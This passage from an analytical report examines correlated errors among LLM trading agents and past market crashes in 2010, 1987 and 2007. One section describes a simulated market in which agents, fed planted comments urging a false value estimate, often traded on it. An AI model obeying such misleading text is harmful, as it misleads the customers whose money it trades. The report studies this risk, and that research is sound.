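Some of the correlation may also reflect sensible behaviour. If two models both buy a little more when analysts are optimistic, their residuals will be correlated, whether or not the analysts are right. The straight-line fit can add to the correlation, because many traders will stop increasing their orders once the gap becomes very large, and a straight line would leave the same pattern of residuals for all of them.

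The panel also contains none of the strongest current models. Its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is weaker than Opus 4.8, which Robinhood's customers can connect to their accounts.

### Shared wrong answers outside finance

Larger studies of multiple-choice questions support the link between capability and shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

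When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

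More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often on Helm and about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Models from the same company also agreed more often, by 2 points on Helm and nearly 7 on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, sharing a maker made no clear difference. Kim and colleagues therefore found some benefit from using different companies' models. Ross and colleagues did not, but they had far fewer pairs of models in which to detect it.

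Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because accurate models agree often even if they are independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Two that are 50% accurate will match on only 50%. The basic version of the measure is

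(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

If two models with 90% accuracy match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Zero means they match only as often as independent models would. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Because the comparisons were between developers, companies reusing their own data and earlier models can't explain the trend. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain it either. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

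### Is the answer key wrong?

If 3% of the questions in a test have the wrong answer marked as correct, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on those questions, and their answers will match. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from mistakes in the answer key.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for bad questions by flagging those that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 image-recognition models, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images with suspect labels.

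The results from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues probably overstate how much the strongest models' real mistakes overlap. Recomputing the results with a corrected answer key would show by how much. Kim and colleagues mention a related limitation, which is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose the same nearly correct answers. This objection doesn't apply to the trading experiment, which has no answer key.

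### Does using another company's model help?

Other evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), on LLMs that grade other models' answers, found that models from different families made less similar errors on one dataset but not consistently on others. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Google and Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of two Alibaba models of different sizes.

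*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives more support to mixing models. It compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems and found that programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models. Combining different models brought the failures closest to independence. Even so, majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model.

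Together, these results suggest that two different models are usually more independent than two copies of one model, but that knowing which company made each model is a poor guide to how much more independent they are. Choosing models because they are different can also mean choosing worse ones. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) found that one measure of diversity had a correlation of about 0.97 or higher with the models' average inaccuracy, so it almost entirely measured how weak they were. On MMLU-Pro, a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of the 4,060 possible combinations.

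### Forecasts of real events

Traders mostly forecast uncertain events, so multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to their mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes them as a single forecaster with random noise.

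That number is much less striking than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The outcome is the same for every model, so it creates a correlation by itself. Imagine two forecasters who give independent random numbers between 10% and 90%, on questions where half the answers are yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts 0.053, so the error correlation is

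0.25 / (0.25 + 0.053) = 0.82.

Two people guessing at random would therefore appear more alike than the three models did. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro's comparison with them is valid only if the studies of human forecasters calculated errors in the same way on similar questions.

A simpler and more convincing result in the same study is that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel out the bias. However, the models are old, and Spiro found no clear sign that their errors had affected people's forecasts on Metaculus.

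### What correlated agents did to a simulated price

Ross and colleagues also tested LLM agents trading together in a simulated market. The asset's value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other traders placed random orders, and a market maker always offered to buy and sell, with a fixed 0.5% spread between its two prices. Each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buy and sell orders.

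In each market, all the agents ran on the same model. As agents replaced more of the random traders, the average gap between price and value shrank steadily for all three models. The results for markets with only agents were as follows:

| Model | Shares bought per 1 of gap (λ) | Average distance from value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
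| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The weakest of the three models kept the price closest to the asset's value because it traded most aggressively. The agents had an easy task, since each received an estimate of that value along with the price. Shared behaviour helped here because the agents were mostly right and all pushed the price towards the asset's value.

The same market became much less accurate when the agents received misleading text. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. The price moved further from the asset's value as the share of agents grew. With no random traders left, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 traded in the right direction 54% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6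 42%. With ordinary mixed commentary, all three always traded in the right direction.

The multiple of five to seven is hard to reconcile with the rules of the simulation. Random orders push the price up as often as down, so if the price starts at 100, a market of random traders should miss the value by at least 10 on average. Five to seven times that error would be at least 50 to 70. Agents trading as if the commentary were entirely true would have left the price only about 26 to 31 too low. That is still roughly three times the error of a random market, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

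This experiment mostly tests whether agents follow text that tells them which estimate to use. The most capable model was wrong most often, perhaps because it followed the text most faithfully, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Real traders also see conflicting commentary, and a trader who ignored the false comments could profit by buying the underpriced asset. Still, the result fits Hu and Zhao's finding that models often repeated an analyst's false rating even when the rest of the report supported a different one.

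The shared error in this test came from the text, so using several models might not have prevented it. Ross and colleagues make this point by dividing the variance of the residual into three parts: one shared by agents on the same model family (A), one shared by all agents because they see the same things (E), and one unique to each agent (U). The correlation between two agents' residuals is (A + E)/(A + E + U) if they are from the same family and E/(A + E + U) if they are from different families. Mixing families removes A but leaves E. Ross and colleagues did not run a market with a mix of models, so the size of each part remains unknown.

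The simulation also can't show a crash caused by vanishing liquidity, because the market maker never withdraws. Ross and colleagues write that the agents in the first experiment amplified "peak instability", but they report only averages for it.

### How many independent traders is that?

The effective number of independent traders turns a correlation into something easier to picture. It is the number of fully independent traders whose average error would be as large as that of the correlated group. N independent traders have an average error variance of σ²/N. Setting this equal to the variance in the risk-floor formula gives

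effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.48, eight traders are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to 2.06. Adding more traders can never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, extended this to a market where customers use models from several companies in unequal proportions. His estimate of the average correlation is

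ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Here c is the correlation between different companies' models, which he sets at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' results. H measures market concentration as the sum of the companies' squared market shares, so it equals 1 if one company has the whole market. The share of each agent's view that comes from its customer's own circumstances is h, which he sets at 0.4.

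In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. The average correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49, and the effective number of independent traders is about 2.0 however many customers there are. The table compares this with other market structures. The first row applies the same formula to a single company.

| Market for models | Effective number |
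|---|---|
| One company supplies every model | 1.7 |
| Current shares of chatbot use | 2.0 |
| Current shares of business spending on models | 2.7 |
| Very many companies of equal size | 3.5 |

These estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Kohli chooses the value of h rather than measuring it, and tries values from 0.2 to 0.9. At current chatbot shares, that range gives an effective number between 1.5 and 12. If most agents tailor their trades to each customer, the problem is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

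The figure for very many companies also depends on the 0.48 correlation between different companies' models, which comes from seven models. If that correlation were 0.2, the effective number would be 8.3 with many equal companies but only 2.3 at current chatbot market shares. So the case for encouraging more model providers depends on a number that researchers have barely measured. Chatbot market shares are also only a rough proxy for the shares of models used in trading.

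Prices can be accurate even when the effective number is 2, because the formula doesn't include the size of each trader's errors. Two accurate traders can have a smaller average error than 100 poor ones. Kohli uses the formula in a simulated market to study whether correlated agents cause crashes.

### When every firm chooses the better algorithm

Firms may choose the same model even when shared errors hurt them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how this can happen in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither did.

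Consider three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. Suppose each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Working this through with one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use gives the average value of a firm's hire:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
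| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 6.18, although each would get 6.21 if neither used it. When both firms use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, and any mistake in the list affects both hires. With a separate ranking, the second firm may spot a good candidate the first one missed.

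The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics have overstated the dangers of shared algorithms. Earlier models assume that separate decision-makers make independent errors, but people share biases too. If firms are free to choose, the total value of the hires is at least half the best possible total, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related hiring market.

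Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single shared algorithm can combine many different ones. In their simulated market of 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of several independent estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared a single estimate. They doubt that combining estimates is always practical, because someone has to pay to collect all the separate information. But firms have a reason to look for information their rivals lack, because it lets them hire people those rivals overlook.

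In finance, the equivalent argument is that a trader who spots an error shared by every popular model can profit from it. The trader needs enough money to wait until the price corrects, which may take a long time if the agents keep pushing it the wrong way.

Financial markets also differ from hiring because many funds can sell the same share at once, and a better shared model doesn't prevent this. When fifty firms use the same excellent ranking, each candidate still takes only one job, and the other firms hire the next people on the list. But if fifty funds use the same excellent model and it correctly lowers its estimate of a share's value by 5%, they may all try to sell within the same minute and push the price far below that estimate.

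## How synchronized orders became a crash on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. This event, now called the flash crash, is one of the best-documented cases of automated traders selling while buyers disappeared. The programs followed fixed rules and none was an LLM, but many of them reacted to the same price moves within the same few minutes, as LLM agents might.

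The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, jointly published the official account in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reproduce its main findings in *The Flash Crash* (Journal of Finance, 2017). The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. At the time, each contract was worth about $55,000 and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

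### A market already losing its buyers

Investors were uneasy about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming US jobs report. Schapiro (2010), then SEC chair, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. New York time. It then lost another 573 points, or 5.49%, in five minutes. At its lowest, the index was about 1,000 points below the previous day's close, so descriptions of a 1,000-point fall within minutes include losses from earlier in the day.

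Buyers in the E-mini market had been leaving for hours. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what investigators at the two agencies found when they rebuilt the order book. The table combines Berman's figures with the joint report's count for the final moment.

| Time | Contracts that standing buy orders could absorb |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | about 100,000 |
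| Mid-afternoon | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | under 1,050 |

The most visible part of the order book didn't show this decline. Berman says the number of orders within 0.1% of the current price held steady all morning and for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best buy and sell offers also stayed narrow, even when the price was falling fast.

### A program that sold in proportion to volume

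At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its large portfolio of shares against a further fall. According to the joint report, this was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

The group used a program that splits a big order into many small ones. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no price limit and no minimum duration.

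Selling in proportion to volume is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. The method fails when volume rises because traders are passing the same contracts around. Suppose other traders account for 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times in all. Total volume then settles at

20,000 / (1 − 0.09k).

If each contract the program sells changes hands once, total volume is about 22,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 2,000 of them. If each changes hands five times, total volume is about 36,400 a minute and the program sells about 3,300, or 65% more, although no additional investor wants to own the contracts. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, volume and the program's selling rate both keep rising.

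High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within thousandths of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first to buy the futures contracts from the fund group. They soon had as many as they were willing to hold and began selling. The combined selling drove the futures down about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

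Trading was most extreme between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Total trading was therefore around 55,000 contracts in roughly 15 seconds, compared with about 1,500 in a typical 15 seconds on the three previous days. Trading was more than 35 times its normal speed, and there were almost no buyers left.

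### The pause and the rebound

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard, called stop logic, pauses the market when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would move the price too far. For the E-mini, that meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set the reopening price.

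The E-mini reopened three ticks (0.75 points) higher and rose more than 40 points over the next three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange. The fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes after it. It therefore sold almost two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the collapse. The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash, since the market absorbed faster selling once buyers had returned.

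### The fall in individual shares

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. By CME Group's timings, 3M reached its low of $67.98 at 2:45:47 and Procter & Gamble its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about two minutes and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. One trade in Apple went through at almost $100,000 a share.

Some Accenture shares sold for a cent because the real buy orders ran out and sell orders reached "stub quotes". These were placeholder offers that market makers often posted at absurd prices, never expecting anyone to accept them. Many of the sellers were small investors with stop orders that triggered as prices fell.

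According to the joint report, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Trading venues cancelled the one-cent trades, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel every trade more than 60% off the market price. This cut-off left some sellers with large losses. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its low, so sales at that price did not qualify for cancellation.

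### Why so many firms stopped buying together

SEC staff spent the summer interviewing the firms that normally supply liquidity. Berman reports that these firms had hit limits on their positions, risk, losses and computer systems. They also couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on wrong prices would have been unsafe, and many firms didn't want to trade even if the prices were right.

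Each limit made sense for the firm that set it, because stopping after a certain loss protects a firm from bankruptcy or a faulty program. But a fall large enough to trigger one firm's limit will trigger similar limits at other firms, and each firm that stops trading makes the next fall larger. This could happen without the firms sharing a program or watching one another's orders. *Market liquidity* (IESE, 2026), by the economists Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, traces the problem to a market that stops absorbing risk when traders can't see how much others are buying or selling.

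The firms also didn't all pause at exactly the same time. Some had stopped while others were still selling, which was worse than if all of them had stopped at once. Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were already down 23% a minute before their low. Almost 500,000 shares traded in the next minute, and he calculates that about $25 million of buying at that price would have prevented the further fall. The price rose more than 25% in the following five minutes, so anyone who had bought would have made a large profit.

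### Sixteen accounts with room for 4,000 contracts

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 3–6 May, with codes identifying the buying and selling accounts. Unlike public data, these records let them see who bought what the fund group sold.

They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume, and it stayed close to that position from minute to minute. The 16 most active intermediaries became "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, around 190 accounts a day, "Market Makers". Accounts that ended a day having bought or sold a large net amount became "Fundamental Buyers" or "Fundamental Sellers". Very small accounts had their own group, and the remainder were "Opportunistic Traders", many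 of whom probably traded on price differences between markets. Intermediaries were labelled by their trading before the crash, so a firm that behaved unusually during it stayed in its group.

The intermediaries had little capacity to hold contracts. The 16 High Frequency Traders had accounted for 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days, but their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts over the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. Between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, and Opportunistic Traders took most of the difference.

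That imbalance is almost the same size as the fund group's sale of 35,000 contracts in the same period. Subtracting that sale would leave long-term buying and selling close to balance. The comparison can't prove that the sale caused the crash, because some of the other sellers may have been reacting to the falling price, and the low price may have attracted some of the buyers.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the fall or amplify it?

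Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the intermediaries' holdings moved with the price, second by second, and tested whether that relationship changed on the day of the crash. While prices fell, they found a significant change for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders. The test covered only about 800 seconds of falling prices, so it could have missed a modest change among High Frequency Traders, although that was enough data to detect the change among Market Makers.

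Traders can make a crash worse just by trading as usual. On normal days, High Frequency Traders were good at selling just before the price dropped. They made up 34% of the selling that hit standing buy orders overall, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best buy price fell, and only 15% once it had fallen. They behaved in much the same way on 6 May. When thousands of buy orders are waiting, this behaviour speeds up a price change by a moment, but when few are left, it uses them up. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts this way, and the price fell considerably further as they did so.

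Berman reaches a similar view from stock market data. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, about as much as usual, and became net sellers as the market fell. He rejects the claims that they started the crash and that they steady prices.

The evidence therefore points to amplification, but nobody has measured how much. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how holdings and prices moved together and make no claim about cause. They also weren't fully independent of the official account, since several had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

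### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the fund group's sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund group made less than 5% of all sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. Other traders didn't know the size of the order.

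The sale's share of total volume understates its importance. High-frequency traders could trade 27,000 contracts while adding only 200 to their holdings, but every contract the fund group sold needed a buyer willing to keep it. CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, since the selling began on its exchange. CME Group (2015) later said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market didn't cause the crash. That is a generous reading of the joint report, which identified a sale in the futures market as the trigger.

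The size of the fall is hard to explain. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) compares it with two predictions. The conventional view is that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers prices by about 1%, which predicts a fall of 0.03%. The paper's own method assumes that large sales move very active markets much more than that, and it predicts a fall of 0.61%. The E-mini actually fell 5.12%.

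Even by the more generous method, the size of the sale accounts for only about an eighth of the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of selling made the fall larger. Another possible explanation is that the market was already fragile, which their predictions leave out and which fits well with the disappearance of buy orders. The sale was probably necessary for the crash, but it would have done far less damage on a calmer day.

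### When the link between markets broke

Selling spread from the futures to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. The main equivalent was SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares and trades like a share. When the E-mini fell below SPY, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold SPY or the underlying shares. This gave the fund group access to buyers in both markets, but it also lowered share prices.

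Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this arbitrage link broke down and made the crash worse. Without arbitrage, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices for the same asset on different exchanges moved unusually far apart seconds before the steepest fall. This happened for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily.

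Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, when the gap was widest, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than SPY was selling for, a difference of about $550 a contract. Such a gap would normally vanish almost at once. He estimates that the breakdown cost the fund group between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its sale.

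Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Prices on different exchanges could have drifted apart because arbitrageurs had left or because prices were changing too quickly for every exchange to keep up. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active Opportunistic Traders bought heavily during the crash, probably as part of arbitrage. The two findings are compatible if arbitrage worked for the first several minutes and failed near the end.

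### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with helping to cause the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others. He placed large sell orders far enough above the current price that buyers were unlikely to reach them, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether his orders had contributed to the crash.

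In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used E-mini order data recorded to the millisecond to test whether Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found that sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before it, as expected from Sarao's method. On the sample days they studied, however, imbalances that deep in the order book had little or no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the joint report's explanation fits the data. In their simulation, a similar crash is more likely when there are many fast traders relative to long-term investors.

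Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that Sarao played a role. Some programs may have stopped trading because of the deeper orders, and nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. If one fairly small trader could help erase hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, the market was even more fragile than the official account suggests.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of SPY trades became increasingly delayed at about the time the crash started. Recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started labelling the trades as late. It also began just after the five-second pause, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two explains the recovery. Berman's interviews suggest that the delays were not a main cause of the crash, because most firms that supply liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges.

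### What carries over to LLM agents

LLM agents are too slow to do what the high-frequency traders did. A model that needs several seconds to read the news and choose an order can't buy and resell thousands of contracts a second. It is closer to the fund group, or to the small investors whose stop orders sold shares for a cent, who all depended on other firms to keep buying.

One large seller started the 2010 crash, but thousands of small accounts could also start a crash if their agents react alike. An agent managing a small account has no obvious reason to split its order, so it may sell its entire holding at once. None of these thousands of sales would look suspicious to a broker.

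Agentic accounts still hold modest amounts. It would take about 2.4 million average accounts of this kind on Robinhood to match the fund group's $4.1 billion, roughly 16 times as many as customers had opened by September 2026. Far fewer could matter for a single stock, since about 15,000 such accounts together hold $25 million, the amount of buying that Procter & Gamble lacked in 2010. On an ordinary day, the market would easily absorb a sale of that size in such a large company. The same sale could do real damage if the usual buyers had already left or the company were much smaller.

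Using different models would give limited protection against this kind of selling. The firms that stopped buying in 2010 ran different programs, but similar limits led them to leave the market within minutes of one another. Agents built on different models would also sell at about the same time if their customers told them to sell after a 5% loss.

Slowness could also help. The E-mini was back near its earlier price by 3:08, so an agent that checked prices once an hour might never have noticed the crash. Many of Robinhood's agents also must wait for a customer's approval before each trade. But a delay of only a few minutes can do harm, because an agent may decide to sell when it sees the fall and reach the market after the buyers have gone.

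Unlike the 2010 programs, an LLM agent can look for a reason behind the fall. If it found no bad news about Procter & Gamble, it could buy at a 23% discount. But it would need spare cash and instructions that allowed the purchase, and it would face the same doubt as the firms Berman interviewed, which couldn't tell a bargain from a data error. The bubble experiments are also discouraging, because many LLM traders extrapolated recent price changes even when they knew what the asset was worth. Those traders didn't have to decide within a few minutes, while prices were collapsing and they could see no buyers. Real agents would have more time than the 2010 programs, because US exchanges now pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast.

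## What automated trading has done in real markets

The 2010 flash crash lasted about half an hour, but correlated selling can last for days. In October 1987, large investors sold together because they followed the same rule, and in August 2007, quantitative funds lost money together because they held similar positions. Studies of ordinary trading days, however, mostly find that automated traders keep prices steady or make them more accurate.

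### October 1987: a shared selling rule

Portfolio insurance was designed to give pension funds and other institutions most of the gains of a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much of a portfolio to hold in shares at each price level, which meant selling when prices fell and buying when they rose. Most portfolio insurers traded S&P 500 futures instead of shares because this was faster and cheaper.

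The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash, found that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Under the typical model, a fund would sell over 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. One fund could do this easily, but if all of them did, they would have to sell at least $12 billion.

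The US stock market fell about 10% from Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October 1987, after an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion by then, so under their models they still had to sell at least $8 billion more. One adviser told its client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas and could see that the insurers were behind, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

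| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Futures sold by portfolio insurers | Their share of futures sales, excluding market makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | $0.5 billion | 14% |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | $2.8 billion | 38% |

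On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. As in 2010, arbitrageurs passed the selling from futures to shares until the link between the two markets broke. Delays in the New York exchange's order system drove many of them away after about 2 p.m. Futures then dropped far below the value of the shares, which scared off potential buyers of shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

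The insurers sold nearly $14 billion of futures and shares over the five days, well short of the $20 billion to $30 billion that their formulas required. The task force concluded that the insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since the market could absorb any one insurer's sales but not everyone's at once.

### How much of the 1987 crash did the rule cause?

Portfolio insurers made up only about a seventh of trading in shares and futures on Monday, 19 October 1987. London was down 10% before New York opened, so the insurers' sales that day can't have caused its fall, although fear of them may have contributed. The CFTC (1988) also cast "substantial doubt" on whether a cascade of futures selling and arbitrage explained Monday morning's fall. Many shares hadn't started trading, so the published index still used Friday's prices for them and made futures look much cheaper relative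 to shares than they were.

Tuesday's events are better evidence against the insurers. Futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago exchange suspended trading in them. With most insurers unable to sell, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures trading resumed. But the suspension also left buyers of shares without a cheaper alternative in futures, so the insurers may not have caused all of this pattern.

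The insurers probably didn't start the fall, but they made it much deeper. Their rule was most dangerous after a period of success, because funds that felt insured had bought more shares while the market was rising, which helped push prices up and left them with more to sell.

### August 2007: similar positions

The funds that lost money in August 2007 mostly ran "market-neutral" strategies. They bought shares that their models rated attractive and bet against an equal value of shares rated unattractive, so a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. Their models often used the same well-known signals, such as whether a share was cheap relative to the company's accounts or had recently risen.

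*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) collects press reports of quantitative funds' losses that month. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. A Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%.

The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo built five portfolios that such funds might have held. Three bought shares that were cheap by some accounting measure, and two bought shares whose price or earnings had been rising. Each bought the top tenth of companies by its measure and bet against the bottom tenth. Khandani and Lo tracked the portfolios at five-minute intervals, using about 805 million trades in S&P 1500 companies.

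"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" reports signs that one or more large funds had started selling long/short stock portfolios in July. A burst of selling followed on 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. As the funds' holdings fell in price, other funds with similar portfolios lost money and had to sell too. On 8 August, the simulated portfolios based on price or earnings trends began to lose heavily. The losses reversed sharply on 10 August, and by the close on 13 August all five simulated portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of 8 August.

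Debt turned this temporary dip into large losses. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund following the price-trend signal with $8 of positions for each $1 of its own money would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August. Many funds would have cut their positions at that point, taking the losses and missing most of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen. It usually made money, but on 8 August it lost an average of 0.62% on positions held for an hour. They suspect that real traders using such strategies, mostly hedge funds with no duty to stay in the market, pulled out in response. Anyone who set up the daily version of the strategy on 8 August and held it for five days would have earned 8.2%, a large reward for supplying liquidity when few others were willing to.

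Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative" and their evidence indirect, since they never saw any fund's trades. They think the original seller may have needed cash because of losses in an unrelated market, such as mortgages. Still, forced selling explains the timing of the losses and the quick rebound more easily than bad news about hundreds of companies does.

The funds didn't have to copy one another for this to happen, because they had studied the same research and bought the same kinds of shares. LLM agents that learned about investing from much the same text could also end up with similar portfolios, even if each one chose separately.

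### Correlated algorithms that didn't raise volatility

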